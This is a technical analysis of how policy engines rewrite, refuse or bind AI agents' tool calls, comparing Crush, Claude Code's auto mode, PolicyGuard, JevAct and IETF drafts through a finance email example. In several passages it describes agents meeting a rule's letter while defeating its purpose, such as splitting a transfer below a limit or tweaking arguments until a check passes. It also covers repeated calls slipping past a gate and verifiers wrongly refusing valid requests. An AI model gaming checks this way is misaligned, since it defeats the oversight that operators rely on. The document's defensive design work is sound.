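Crush's *Hooks* explains that the coding agent Crush runs hooks in parallel but applies their rewrites in the order of the configuration file. Each hook returns a patch containing only the fields it changes. If the model calls the shell tool with the command `npm test` and a timeout of 60,000 milliseconds, a hook can return just the new command, `bun test`, and the timeout stays the same. When two hooks change the same field, Crush uses the value from the one later in the file. If any hook denies the call, Crush discards all the patches.

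Crush's documentation says its partial patch intentionally differs from Claude Code, where the new input completely replaces the old one. Full replacement is riskier when several layers rewrite a call. Suppose one hook returns the finance email with expanded recipients and the original body, while another returns it with the alias and a masked body. If the runtime keeps the first version, the auditor receives the account number, and if it keeps the second, Rule R can't test the alias still in the recipient field. Partial patches would keep both the expanded recipients and the masked body.

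The condition for two patches to combine safely is easy to state. Let x ⊕ p be the call x after patch p has overwritten the fields it contains. Then

(x ⊕ p) ⊕ q = (x ⊕ q) ⊕ p

holds for every call x exactly when p and q agree on every field they share. Patches to different fields can go in either order. Full replacement is the extreme case in which every patch contains every field, so any two different rewrites conflict. Crush's patches can also conflict in this way inside a nested object, because Crush replaces such an object as a whole instead of merging its contents.

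#### Two rewrites of one field

Suppose an email has the subject line "Paid from account 44172290 today". One layer replaces any eight-digit number with four asterisks, and another shortens subject lines to 24 characters. The result depends on the order of the layers and on whether the later layer works on the earlier layer's output or on the original text.

| How the layers combine | Mask first, shorten second | Shorten first, mask second |
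|---|---|---|
| Each layer edits the previous layer's output | Paid from account **** t | Paid from account 441722 |
| Each layer edits the original, and the later result wins | Paid from account 441722 | Paid from account **** today |

Two of the four results reveal six digits of the account number. In one, the layers run in sequence with shortening first, so the subject line no longer contains eight digits in a row and the masking layer changes nothing. In the other, both layers work from the original, and the shortened subject line overwrites the masked one. In the bottom right cell the mask survives, but at 28 characters the line exceeds the length limit.

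Judging the rewritten call can still miss the leak. If Rule D uses the same eight-digit pattern as the masking layer, it approves all four subject lines. A final check catches faulty rewrites only to the extent that its test is better than the one used for the rewrite, or at least different.

A runtime could also keep the rewrite from whichever layer finishes last. The same call could then produce a masked subject line in one run and a leaked number in another, depending on how busy the machine was. Crush uses a fixed order to prevent this.

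Redactions are easier to merge than other rewrites. In Wazuh's policy model for inspecting prompts, every redaction rule marks the stretches of text to hide, and the engine combines overlapping stretches into one rewrite. Taking a union of marked stretches is commutative, associative and idempotent, like taking the strictest verdict, so the order of the rules doesn't matter. In the subject line, the masking layer marks characters 19 to 26, and the shortening layer marks everything from character 25 onward. The union runs from character 19 to the end, and replacing it with asterisks gives "Paid from account ****", which hides the whole number and fits the limit.

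This works only for rewrites that remove text from a shared original. If two layers would each insert a different recipient, they still need an order, or a person to choose between them.

### The agent may not know what ran

After a rewrite, the model's conversation history may still contain the original call. The agent may then tell the user that it sent the account number, or write to the auditor again and refer to a number the auditor never received. If a layer changed a file path, the agent may look for its output in the wrong place.

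The usual response is to tell the agent about the rewrite. A Crush hook can return a note, such as "Scrubbed secrets", along with its rewrite, and Crush adds the note to what the model sees. Claude Code has a similar field for adding context. Anthropic recommends wording such notes as plain facts, because text that resembles a system command can trigger the model's defenses against planted instructions. A tool can also report what it did. In Microsoft's tutorial, the email function returns the recipient and body of the email it sent, so a model that reads the result sees the masked text.

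These replies seem adequate, though they depend on somebody writing the note or designing the tool's result to include it. The people overseeing the agent can also be left uninformed. Crush's example script for scrubbing secrets returns "allow" with its rewrite, which skips the permission prompt for every shell command the script handles. Crush's documentation advises leaving out "allow" when a hook only needs to rewrite, but a developer who copies the example will also approve those commands automatically.

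ACS telemetry records that a transform took place but omits the tool's arguments and the replacement text, to keep secrets out of the logs. An investigator who needs to know what the auditor received therefore has to look elsewhere. A company could store the final arguments in a more restricted place, but it would then have another collection of sensitive data to protect.

### A rewrite can change what the user meant

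Microsoft's tutorial contains an example of this problem, apparently by accident. When an email's body contains "TRACK-", the policy replaces the entire body with the fixed sentence "Your case is ready. Tracking token: [REDACTED]". The sample email said the case was ready, so the output looks right. But if an agent under the same policy wrote "Your case is delayed. Tracking token: TRACK-456", the customer would still read that the case was ready. The rewritten email would pass any check for tracking tokens, so judging the call after the rewrite would not reveal the error.

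This is tutorial code, and a production policy would presumably replace only the token. But even a careful mask can defeat the purpose of a message. If the auditor had asked for the account number to trace a payment, the masked summary would look complete but be useless. Similarly, a layer that narrows a search to one folder can lead an agent to conclude that a file doesn't exist.

Supporters of rewriting can answer by limiting which changes a layer may make. Resolving an alias or a relative path makes the call explicit without changing its meaning. Masking removes information, but if the mask is visible, the recipient can see that something is missing. Changing an amount or choosing another recipient is much harder to defend. For example, cutting a $5,000 transfer to a permitted maximum of $1,000 satisfies the limit but leaves an invoice mostly unpaid, which may be worse than not paying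 it yet.

An engine can also keep the original call in the snapshot next to the rewritten one. Rules about the attempt, such as one that looks for signs of an attack, would then check the original, while Rules D and R check the version that will run. This largely addresses the concern that a mask could hide a hijacked agent's behavior, but it doesn't solve the problem of the unpaid invoice. A policy layer can calculate the largest transfer the rules allow, but it can't determine whether a partial payment would be useful to the person who requested the transfer.

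## Refuse the call and let the agent propose a corrected one

Under this approach, the engine either allows a call or refuses it with a reason, but never edits it. After a refusal, the agent can propose a different call, which the engine evaluates as a new one.

The main advantage of refusing is that the call that runs is the one the engine judged. Every layer returns only a verdict, so the engine can apply the strictest one, and designers don't have to order the rewriting layers, merge two rewrites of one subject line, or decide whether to re-evaluate a rewritten call. A denial is final for that call, but the agent can still reach the user's goal another way.

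The agent also has an accurate record of what it did, because the arguments in that record are the ones the tool received. It can often choose a better correction than a policy layer could, because it has the user's request and the rest of the conversation. For example, when a $5,000 transfer exceeds a $1,000 limit, the agent can ask the user whether to seek approval, pay part of the invoice now, or wait.

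### From refusal to new proposal

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, describe a simple version of the loop:

1. The agent proposes a tool call that would change a record, such as cancelling a booking.
2. Before the tool runs, a series of gates checks the call. Each gate is a short piece of code that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". It can't change the database, and it calls no model.
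3. If no gate rejects the call, it runs unchanged. (A gate whose code crashes also lets the call through.)
4. If a gate rejects the call, the tool doesn't run. The agent receives a structured message with the gate's reason in place of the tool's result.
5. The agent plans again. It may look up a missing record, ask the user a question, propose a new call, or explain that the request isn't possible.
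6. Any new call goes through the gates again.

The first gate that rejects a call ends the check, and the agent sees only that gate's reason. A call that breaks two rules may therefore take two rounds to fix. The system in *Think Before You Act* (2026) avoids this by listing every violation it finds.

Code can't easily check a rule such as "the customer must confirm the booking details first", because the confirmation happens in the conversation. *PolicyGuard* classifies 29 of the 43 rules in one airline policy as depending on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. Its verifier is a language model that reads the whole conversation, goes through a checklist for the proposed call, and either passes the call or writes one to three sentences explaining what is wrong and what to do next.

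### Effects on task success

The main experiments use τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company under a written policy. The airline's tools carry out well-formed calls even when the policy forbids them. With gpt-4o-mini, a small, old model, Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of failures left the database in the wrong state without any error message.

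Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates for the airline policy. The first blocks cancellations that the fare, timing or insurance rules don't permit, the second checks baggage allowances, the third blocks changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth blocks changes to a record that the agent hasn't read. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over five attempts at each of 50 tasks, and a larger run with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent solved on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With the newer gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they didn't repeat that test, and the 95% interval for the gain extends down to 0.4 points. They wrote and tested the gates on the same set of tasks, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller.

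The gates differed a lot in quality. The audit in the table below includes a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, that Reddy and colleagues left out of the main experiment. A rejection counts as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution includes the blocked call.

| Gate | Rejections | Wrong rejections | Change in success without this gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 0 | −2 points |
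| Read before write | 90 | 20 | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 3 | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 0 | +4 points |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost all of the gain. It never blocked a correct call, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered success. The removal test is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because success fell by only 2 points, far less than the total gain of 12. Perhaps other gates stop some of the same cancellations when this one is removed.

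After the cancellation gate refuses a call, the agent often has little need to propose a corrected one. In one task, a customer gives false details to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates solved it in 16 of 16 attempts, while agents without them solved it in at most 1 of 16. The agent only had to stop, so it presumably never needed to find a corrected call.

PolicyGuard's airline results follow a similar pattern. The agent should refuse the customer's request in 24 of the tasks and make a change in the other 26. *PolicyGuard* reports that, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the share of refusal tasks solved on all four attempts rose from 75% to 100%, while the share for tasks that required a change stayed at 19.2%. The pooled results for GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also show no clear improvement on tasks that required a change. So there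 is good evidence that refusing calls stops bad ones, but much weaker evidence that it leads agents to make good ones.

Kang, Yu and Hwang, who also developed PolicyGuard, got better results on such tasks with a second system. *POLICYGUIDE* (2026) turns the policy into a graph of required steps. Before the agent answers each customer message, a verifier model works out which step the request has reached and tells the agent what to do next. If the agent still attempts a change that the graph doesn't yet authorize, the runtime removes the call and asks the verifier for new guidance. The runtime never replays the removed call, so the agent has to propose it again. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT 5.4 solved on all four attempts.

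| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide's advantage over PolicyGuard is clear only in telecom, and the differences in the other two domains could be due to chance. Telecom agents mostly guide customers through repairs on their own phones, so in some conversations the agent makes no tool call that a guard could refuse.

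Kang and colleagues prove that refusing a call can come too late. A partial conversation τ is valid if some continuation of it would comply with the whole policy. A first deviation is an agent action e that turns a valid τ into an invalid τe. No continuation of τe complies with the policy, so refusing a later call can't restore compliance. Checking tool calls can therefore guarantee compliance only if every possible first deviation is itself a checked call, even if the checker never errs.

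PolicyGuide therefore does most of its work before there is a call to refuse, so its telecom gain is better evidence for early advice than for refusal. The graph also made a large difference on a 40-task telecom subset. The full system solved 67.5% of the tasks on all four attempts, compared with 35.0% for a version whose verifier ran on the same schedule but had only the plain policy text.

### Whether the reason matters, or only the second chance

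An agent might do better after a refusal simply because it gets to try again. *Think Before You Act* tests this. Its system, JevAct, checks facts in the tool records with code and uses a small model to answer yes-or-no questions about the conversation. If JevAct flags a proposed change, it discards the draft, and the agent tries again with feedback. In a control condition, the system sends back every proposed change once, whether or not anything is wrong with it.

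For GPT-4.1, the real checks raised the share of airline tasks solved in all three runs from 26% to 40%, while indiscriminate flagging raised it only to 28%. For gpt-oss-120b, indiscriminate flagging raised the share from 32% to 42%, as much as the real checks did, so that model's whole gain seems to come from reconsidering its calls.

*PolicyGuard* includes a related control in which GPT 5.4 reviewed its own proposed changes using the verifier's policy and checklist. Self-review raised the rate of success on all four attempts from 46% to 50%, while the separate verifier raised it to 58%. This suggests that an independent verdict improves on self-review, at least for that model.

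Neither control isolates the effect of the reason's wording. A researcher could test that by keeping the same gates and comparing a specific reason with a bare "denied". Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of their gain may come from the message rather than the block, and they leave the comparison to future work.

### Extra turns, repeated refusals and abandoned tasks

Refusals lengthen conversations. On airline tasks that required a change, unguarded agents took 18 to 23 turns on average, counting both sides, and *PolicyGuard* added between 1.7 and 3.8. It raised the average task time from 32 to 45 seconds with GPT 5.4 and from 68 to 112 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and added less than two cents in fees per task. PolicyGuide is much more expensive because its verifier runs at every customer message. Kang and colleagues report that the verifier alone cost 34 to 56 cents per task and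 that conversations took about five and a half times as long.

Agents that make fewer mistakes have less extra text to read. *Think Before You Act* reports that in telecom, JevAct sent back 1.91 drafts per conversation with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agent read about 33% more text in total. With Claude Opus 5.5, JevAct sent back 0.10 drafts per conversation, and the agent read about 3% more text.

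Some agents never propose an acceptable call after a refusal. In one of the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues examined, gpt-4o-mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. A wrong refusal is worse because the agent has no mistake to correct. PolicyGuard's verifier once rejected a change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" instead of the single word "yes". According to *PolicyGuard*, the guarded agent solved that task in one of four attempts, while the unguarded agent solved it every time.

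JevAct and PolicyGuide both prevent endless loops by eventually letting calls run unchecked. JevAct allows two revisions of a proposed change and then runs the next proposal without checking it. PolicyGuide's gate removes one call and then stops checking until the customer's next message. When Kang and colleagues forced ten repeats of a forbidden call at each of 13 saved points in conversations, all 130 got past the gate.

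This defeats much of the purpose of the approach, because the policy engine no longer checks the last correction. An agent that ignores the advice and tries again will succeed. It would be safer to keep blocking the call and escalate to a person after a set number of refusals, similar to ai-tool-guard's three-failure rule.

Agents can also abandon a task they could have finished. PolicyGuide failed in 18 of 160 telecom attempts. In ten, the verifier told the agent to hand the customer to a human even though the policy still offered a repair. In the other eight, the agent announced a transfer but didn't make the transfer call in time.

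JevAct applies the refusal loop to this problem. In telecom, it checks an agent's attempt to hand off or give up and sends the attempt back with a list of the remaining troubleshooting steps. All eight models in the telecom test improved. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model without JevAct, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 74.6% to 82.5%. But this result may depend on the simulated customer, which GPT-4.1 played. *Think Before You Act* also reports a test with gpt-oss-120b as the customer, where the gain did not appear (a change of −1.8 points, 95% interval −7.9 to +4.4).

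### The letter of a rule and its purpose

When the engine gives a detailed reason for a refusal, the agent learns which test it failed and may change the call only enough to pass. Suppose the engine refuses the $5,000 transfer with the message "transfers above $1,000 need approval". The agent could then propose five transfers of $1,000. The engine would check each one separately and allow it, although the company presumably wanted somebody to approve a payment totaling $5,000.

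The closest evidence concerns skipped steps, such as cancelling a reservation without opening it first. *PolicyGuard* compares its verifier with ToolGuard, an earlier system that checks calls with generated Python code and returns fixed error messages. With ToolGuard, the share of executed changes that followed a skipped lookup rose for all three models, from 14.7% to 35.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents probably changed the arguments until the call passed, without doing the missing lookup. With PolicyGuard, whose messages name the missing step, Sonnet's share fell to 4.2%.

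This suggests that a specific reason can serve a rule's purpose if it includes a step to take, not just a test to pass. Later results from Kang and colleagues are less encouraging. In successful airline tasks, GPT 5.4 skipped a required lookup before 32.5% of its changes with PolicyGuard, compared with 25.4% with no guard. In telecom, PolicyGuard raised the number of successful attempts from 79 to 88 out of 160, but the number that also followed the required procedure fell from 28 to 21. With PolicyGuide, 142 attempts succeeded, but 52 of those still broke the procedure.

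These figures measure skipped steps, not deliberate evasion, so they don't show how often an agent would split a transfer. Hiding the reason for a refusal seems a poor defense, because an agent can find a $1,000 limit by trying smaller amounts, and one that is honestly trying to comply would lose information it needs. A limit on the day's total would stop the split transfers even if the agent knew about it.

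A corrected call can also comply with the policy, and so pass a second check, without doing what the user wanted. *Think Before You Act* examined 260 proposed changes and found 101 incorrect, yet 42 of those passed every question that the system had derived from the policy. These 42 were mistakes about what the customer had asked for, which the questions didn't cover because they were based on the company's rules.

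### The finance email: a loop or a mask

Under this approach, the engine can't replace the "finance-team" alias in the email with addresses. It can either look up the list's members only to judge the call, or refuse the alias and ask the agent for explicit addresses. The second option ensures that the call the engine judges is the one that runs, but it adds an extra round before the engine can apply Rule D.

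Suppose the engine looks up the list, finds the auditor and refuses the email under Rule D. The agent could then remove the number, drop the auditor, or send the full summary to colleagues and a masked copy to the auditor. A simple masking layer can only hide the number from everyone on the list, including colleagues who may need it.

The mask saves a round with the model and is more predictable, because it produces the same text every time. An agent that rewrites the email might format the number as "4417 2290" for readability, and a version of Rule D that looks for eight digits in a row would then approve the message. The agent might also give up on an email that the mask would have repaired.

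If Rule R also forbids the auditor, masking alone isn't enough. An engine that reports only the first broken rule may then have to refuse the masked email too.

For a mechanical fix such as masking, the engine could put the exact replacement text in its refusal. PolicyGuide's verifier does something similar. When it authorizes a change, its instructions to Kang and colleagues' agents must state the exact arguments. The finance agent could copy the masked text into a new call, or choose a different fix if the user needs the number. This would still take one more round than having the engine mask the text itself, but the agent would know exactly what it had sent to the auditor.

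## Tie each verdict to the exact call and check again at execution

A corrected call can still change before it reaches the tool. Suppose the finance agent removes the account number from its email and a manager approves the new text. If a retry then sends an older draft, or a hook adds a recipient, nobody has approved the message that goes out. To prevent this, a verdict authorizes only one set of arguments for a limited time. Immediately before the tool runs, the enforcement point checks that the arguments match and the verdict has not expired.

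The other approaches depend on every layer following agreed rules. Judging the rewritten call protects the email only if no layer rewrites it afterwards, and refusing calls instead of editing them works only if no layer makes edits. A new plugin or a badly written retry loop can break these rules without anyone noticing. A check just before execution compares the arguments about to reach the tool with the ones the engine judged, and blocks the call if they differ, whatever caused the difference.

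The company then has to trust only the enforcement point and its records, not every component between the engine and the tool. An approval also becomes less useful to an attacker. Das (2026) points out in *tool_use Is Not invoke()* that hashing the arguments keeps an approved search from becoming a sent message. The check can't correct a bad verdict, but it takes little time (Das estimates a few milliseconds at most), and a company can add it to any of the other approaches.

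### How binding works

The procedure has six steps:

1. The engine puts the call in a canonical form, which means one standard way of writing the same data. Tool calls usually arrive as JSON, a text format in which `{"amount":100,"currency":"USD"}` and `{"currency":"USD","amount":100}` mean the same thing. A published specification, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the way numbers appear.
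2. The engine computes a digest of that text, a short fingerprint, with a hash function such as SHA-256. Any change to the text gives a different digest for all practical purposes.
3. It stores the digest with the verdict, the version of the rules, an expiry time and a mark that the approval is unused.
4. Just before the tool runs, the enforcement point computes a new digest from the arguments it is about to pass on. It compares this with the stored digest and checks the expiry time and the rule version.
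5. If everything matches, it marks the approval as used. It does so in one indivisible step, so two copies of the call can't both claim the same approval.
6. It runs the tool with the arguments it has just checked.

Let c be the call at hand, t the current time, v the version of the rules now in force and r the stored record. The enforcement point runs c only if

H(canon(c)) = r.digest, t < r.expiry, v = r.version and r.used = false

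The stored digest must be computed when the verdict is made, but Das's sample Python code does not ensure this. Its handler builds a record from the incoming call, including a digest of the arguments, and then compares the same arguments with that record. The two digests always match unless the step that builds the record returns a saved copy. The code checks whether the stored approval has expired or been used, but it never compares the approval's own digest with the live call. Das offers the code only as a sketch, and the draft's written rules are stricter, but a developer who copied the code could let a changed call run on an old approval.

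A program that both judges and runs the call can keep a private copy of the approved arguments and run the call with that copy, so it doesn't need a digest. Digests are useful when an approval passes between programs, or when a company would rather not store a customer's account number with every approval.

#### One changed argument

Suppose a rule requires a person to approve any transfer above $1,000. At 14:00, under version 12 of the rules, a manager approves a call to a tool named `pay_invoice` with these arguments:

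`{"amount":"5000.00","currency":"USD","account":"30518846","invoice":"8841"}`

The approval expires at 14:15. Each row of the table is a separate case.

| What reaches the enforcement point | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The same call at 14:05, with the fields in another order | Runs and uses up the approval |
| The same call at 14:06, after it has already run once | Refused: approval already used |
| A call at 14:05 with the account number 30518864 | Refused: different digest |
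| The same call at 14:20 | Refused: approval expired |
| The same call at 14:05, after version 13 of the rules took effect | Refused: different rule version |

In the third row, two digits of the account number are swapped. A rule about transfer size would give the same verdict as before, but the money would go to the wrong account. In the last row, the engine could also re-evaluate the call under version 13 and ask the manager again only if the new rules require it.

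#### What the digest should cover

A canonical form can be too strict. If one layer writes the amount as "5000" instead of "5000.00", the digests differ and the manager gets a pointless second prompt.

Normalization can also be too loose. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) proposes signed records of what agents did, and removes null values, empty lists and empty objects before computing a digest. Suppose a tool for editing customer files deletes every label when the `labels` list is empty, but leaves the labels alone when the field is missing. Both calls would have the same digest. That might be tolerable in a log, but it would be dangerous in an approval. Das says normalization must preserve the meaning of the data.

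The arguments alone may not identify the action. Two servers can offer tools with the same name, so Das also has the enforcement point compare the server's address. When an agent submits a form in a web browser, the digest has to cover the form's values, because the model's description of its click may be wrong. If the page's web origin (roughly, its site) changes, the earlier approval is no longer valid.

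For the finance email, the engine should compute the digest after expanding the mailing list, because a digest of the alias would stay the same even if someone added an address.

### Expiry, single use and interrupted calls

*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) proposes a set of messages between policy engines and enforcement points. A permit can carry a deadline called `execute_within`, after which it is void. A person's approval has its own deadline and can be used only once. When the action resumes after approval, the engine must evaluate it again, so an emergency stop switched on in the meantime still blocks it.

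Products differ in when they check the approval deadline. In ai-tool-guard's *Approval Workflows*, a request expires after five minutes by default, and the library checks this when the reviewer's answer arrives. Bernstein's *Approval cards* describes how chat programs may keep showing an "approve" button after the deadline. The system uses its own clock and refuses a late click, even if the chat program has restarted since the request.

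Five minutes is too short for a request that arrives on a Friday evening. A longer deadline gives people time to answer, but the facts behind the verdict may change while the call waits. Evaluating the call again when it resumes, as Saha requires, reduces this risk because the person's approval is then only one of the conditions the call must meet.

A single-use approval stops a retry from paying the same invoice twice, but it doesn't guarantee that the invoice gets paid. Suppose the enforcement point marks the approval as used, sends the payment request and crashes before it gets an answer. The payment may or may not have gone through, and the approval can't be used to try again. Marking the approval as used only after the payment is confirmed would allow another attempt, but a restart could then pay twice.

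Saha forbids sending the action again unless the enforcement point can establish that the first attempt had no effect. If the receiving system supports it, the enforcement point should also attach a reference derived from the permit, so that the bank can recognize a duplicate. *The EMILIA Protocol* (Schrock, 2026) puts actions whose outcome is unknown in a separate state, "indeterminate", until authenticated evidence from the outside system settles what happened. Both rules seem right for payments, although somebody has to sort out the uncertain transactions.

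### The Internet-Drafts and their status

Das, Mih, Saha and Schrock published these proposals as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but the drafts below are all individual submissions, which it does not endorse. A draft is valid for at most six months and, according to its standard notice, should be cited only as work in progress.

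Two more drafts belong to the same group. *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) gives the general model behind the digest comparison. In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the approver signs the approval with a key they hold. The signature covers a hash of the action, a reference to the policy, a one-time number, and the receipt's intended audience and validity period.

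| Draft | Main proposal | Version and date | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha, Agent Action Decision Protocol | One-time permits and approvals with deadlines | 01, August 2026 | 21 February 2027 |
| Das, tool_use Is Not invoke() | Digest comparison just before the tool runs | 03, September 2026 | 9 March 2027 |
| Das, Tool Selection Is Not Execution | General model for the same check | 01, August 2026 | 28 February 2027 |
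| Schrock, Authorization Receipts | Approvals signed with the approver's key | 12, August 2026 | 17 February 2027 |
| Schrock, EMILIA Protocol | Separate states from evidence to outcome | 02, July 2026 | 22 January 2027 |
| Mih, Agent Action Capsule | A record of every verdict, including refusals | 02, July 2026 | 7 January 2027 |

Saha and Mih want their drafts to become standards, while both of Das's drafts and the EMILIA Protocol are informational. Das has also published an international patent application on the wider design, and a company should look into that application before adopting the design.

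Not all the drafts bind a verdict to the arguments. Saha's current permit is a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can act. The protocol relies on the enforcement point to perform the action it submitted for approval, and Saha leaves a signed permit with a digest of the exact action to a later version. If a hook swapped two digits of the account number after the engine issued a permit, the protocol's messages would not reveal the change. Schrock's receipts identify the exact action, but Schrock calls a receipt "evidence, not authorization". The organization that relies on the receipt must still decide whether the call may run.

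### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code applies a form of this approach in auto mode, where a classifier reviews calls. Anthropic's documentation, as of November 2026, describes what happens when a hook changes a call:

1. The model writes a call, and Anthropic's server reviews the arguments as the model wrote them.
2. A hook returns changed arguments without a verdict of its own. Claude Code can then deny the call, because the server never reviewed the new arguments.
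3. The model can issue the changed call itself, which puts it before the server.
4. If the model repeats the changed arguments exactly in its next response, the hook runs again. The hook can still deny the call or send it to a person, but Claude Code drops any further rewrite.

An exact repetition of the call serves the same purpose here as a matching digest. For example, if a hook expands "finance-team" into addresses, the model reissues the email with those addresses, the server reviews them, and the hook has nothing left to expand.

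Dropping further rewrites also prevents an endless loop. Otherwise, a hook that added a new timestamp every time would void each review as soon as it finished. The call keeps the old timestamp, which rarely matters, but if a hook inserts a one-time code that expires quickly, the tool may reject the call. Masking hooks are unaffected because the repeated call is already masked.

In interactive terminal sessions and VS Code sessions that connect directly to Anthropic's API, however, a command hook from a settings or plugin file can usually change shell commands and file edits without this denial. The denial can still occur there, for example when a hook has changed an earlier call in the same response. Tools such as `send_email` are not exempt.

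When a hook returns "ask" in auto mode, the call normally skips the classifier and goes to the permission prompt. But if Claude Code's own checks also flag the call, for instance because it writes to a protected path, the classifier can deny it before anyone sees a prompt.

#### Deferred calls

When a session resumes after a hook has returned "defer", the same call triggers the hook again. The hook can then allow the call with the person's answer added to the arguments, deny it, or defer it again. Its first run doesn't constrain this decision, which can use any information available to the hook when the session resumes.

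Anthropic sets no timeout or retry limit on a deferred call, and the session stays on disk for 30 days by default. A call from three weeks ago can still run if the hook allows it, so a team that wants a deadline has to write one into the hook.

The session's permission mode may also have changed. Claude Code starts a resumed run in the mode that any new run would use, not the mode that was active when the hook deferred the call. Plan mode is an exception, with its own conditions. If the call's tool is no longer available, neither the hook nor the call runs.

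### When the approver edits the call

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a firewall for tool calls in which a reviewer sees the full arguments and can choose only "Allow" or "Block". The reviewer can't fix a nearly right call before approving it, so an approved call is always the one the firewall checked.

Other systems allow edits to the call. In one of ai-tool-guard's examples, an agent tries to delete every record in a database. The operator approves the call but limits it to 100 test records. The library merges the operator's changes into the original arguments and runs the edited call.

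The documentation describes no second policy evaluation after such an edit. In ai-tool-guard's pipeline, the checks for injected instructions, valid arguments and policy all come before the approval step, and only a rate limit comes between approval and execution. If a reviewer of the finance email added an outside consultant to the recipients, the pipeline would never apply Rule R to that address. The approval request includes a SHA-256 hash of the tool's name and arguments, but the hash is computed from the original call, so it can't match the edited one.

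TanStack's *Tool Approval* describes a partial check, in which the reviewer's version of the arguments completely replaces the original and the software validates it against the tool's input schema. A schema normally requires the amount to be a number and the recipient to be text, but it usually doesn't specify which firms are approved partners.

Skipping the policy check after a reviewer edits a call seems hard to justify. Reviewers sometimes have more authority than the rules, but someone who is allowed to approve payment summaries doesn't necessarily have the purchasing team's permission to add recipients. Reviewers also make typing errors, and checking the edited call takes almost no time compared with the review itself.

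On a second evaluation, a rule that sends every transfer above $1,000 to a person would also escalate the edited transfer, and the reviewer would get a prompt about their own edit. Axia Studio's *Approval Flows* describes a way to avoid this. The application stores an approval with a hash of the proposed call, starts a new run and gives the policy the approval as evidence. The policy evaluates the call again, and the call runs only if the result is "allow". If the application stored the reviewer's approval with the hash of the edited call, the approval would satisfy the rule about large transfers, but Rule R could still deny the email.

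The edit should also appear in the records. Agent Tool's *Hooks and Input Mutation*, a draft standard, recommends an entry for every rewrite, including those made at a permission prompt. Each entry lists the source of the rewrite, the versions before and after it, the changed fields and the reason. An investigator could then tell whether the model or the reviewer added the consultant's address.

### Repeated prompts and tired approvers

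If every change voids an approval, people have to approve more often. A corrected typo in the email's subject line produces a new digest and a new prompt. Reviewers who see many harmless requests may start approving them without reading, and an approval tied to the exact call then doesn't show that anyone reviewed that call.

Arcjet's *AI agent security* describes a reviewer who sees twenty order lookups and one request to change a code repository, and clicks through all of them. Arcjet sells automated checks as an alternative, so this is a vendor's argument, not a measurement, but the concern is plausible. Schrock also lists fatigue as a weakness of human approval, along with screens that display the action incorrectly. Saha warns that an agent can overwhelm an approver with requests, and recommends rate limits and expiry times.

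The usual reply is that only a change to a relevant field should require a new approval. Das computes the digest over the "load-bearing" attributes of a call. For the transfer, these might be the amount, the currency and the account, so a layer could reword a memo without voiding the approval. The enforcement point then compares H(canon(π(c))) instead of H(canon(c)), where π(c) is the call reduced to its relevant fields.

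This works better for a rule's verdict than for a person's. A rule's verdict can depend only on the fields the rule reads, which a developer can list. A manager who approved the finance email may have relied on anything on the screen, including a polite sentence in the body that no rule reads. Leaving the memo out of the digest would also let another layer insert a customer's account number into it without voiding the approval.

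After any change to a call, a company could have the engine rerun the automated rules but prompt the manager again only if the change affects something the manager was asked to judge. Rerunning the rules is fast. Yuan and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for intercepting and checking a call on a local deployment. The new prompt could highlight the changed fields so that the manager doesn't have to reread the whole email.

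Another way to reduce prompts is to approve a range instead of an exact call. Schrock's architecture includes an optional signed grant that limits the amount, currency and deadline. A manager could approve up to $5,000 in payments to one supplier this week, and the agent could divide that sum among several invoices. The enforcement points need a shared record of what the agent has spent, because two with separate records could each allow the full amount. The manager also gives up the chance to review each invoice, which is reasonable for a familiar supplier but probably not for a new one.

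## When an earlier fix makes another layer's verdict out of date

Comparing digests shows that a call has changed since a layer judged it, but not whether the change matters to the verdict. For example, masking the account number in the finance email matters to Rule D but not to Rule R, which concerns only the recipients. An engine that discards every verdict after each change will repeatedly ask people and models the same questions, while one that keeps every verdict will act on some that no longer fit the call.

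The four positions differ most in how they treat denials. Suppose Rule D denies the email and a masking layer then removes the number. If denials are final, the email stays blocked. If a verdict applies only to the exact call it judged, the denial lapses and the engine has to judge the new version. This sequence can't occur under the other two positions, because either masking finishes before Rule D runs or the correction is left to the agent.

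### The finance email in four orders

Assume for now that the auditor's firm is an approved partner, so only Rule D could stop the email. The table shows what happens when Rule D runs at different points. The results follow from the example's rules and don't describe a particular product.

| When Rule D runs | Its verdict | Final version of the email | Correct verdict on that version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
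| Before expansion, with no masking layer | Allow | Auditor's address, full number | Deny | The number leaks |
| After expansion, before masking | Deny | Auditor's address, masked number | Allow | A safe email stays blocked |
| After expansion and masking | Allow | Auditor's address, masked number | Allow | The masked email goes out |
| Before expansion and masking | Allow | Auditor's address, masked number | Allow | The masked email goes out, by luck |

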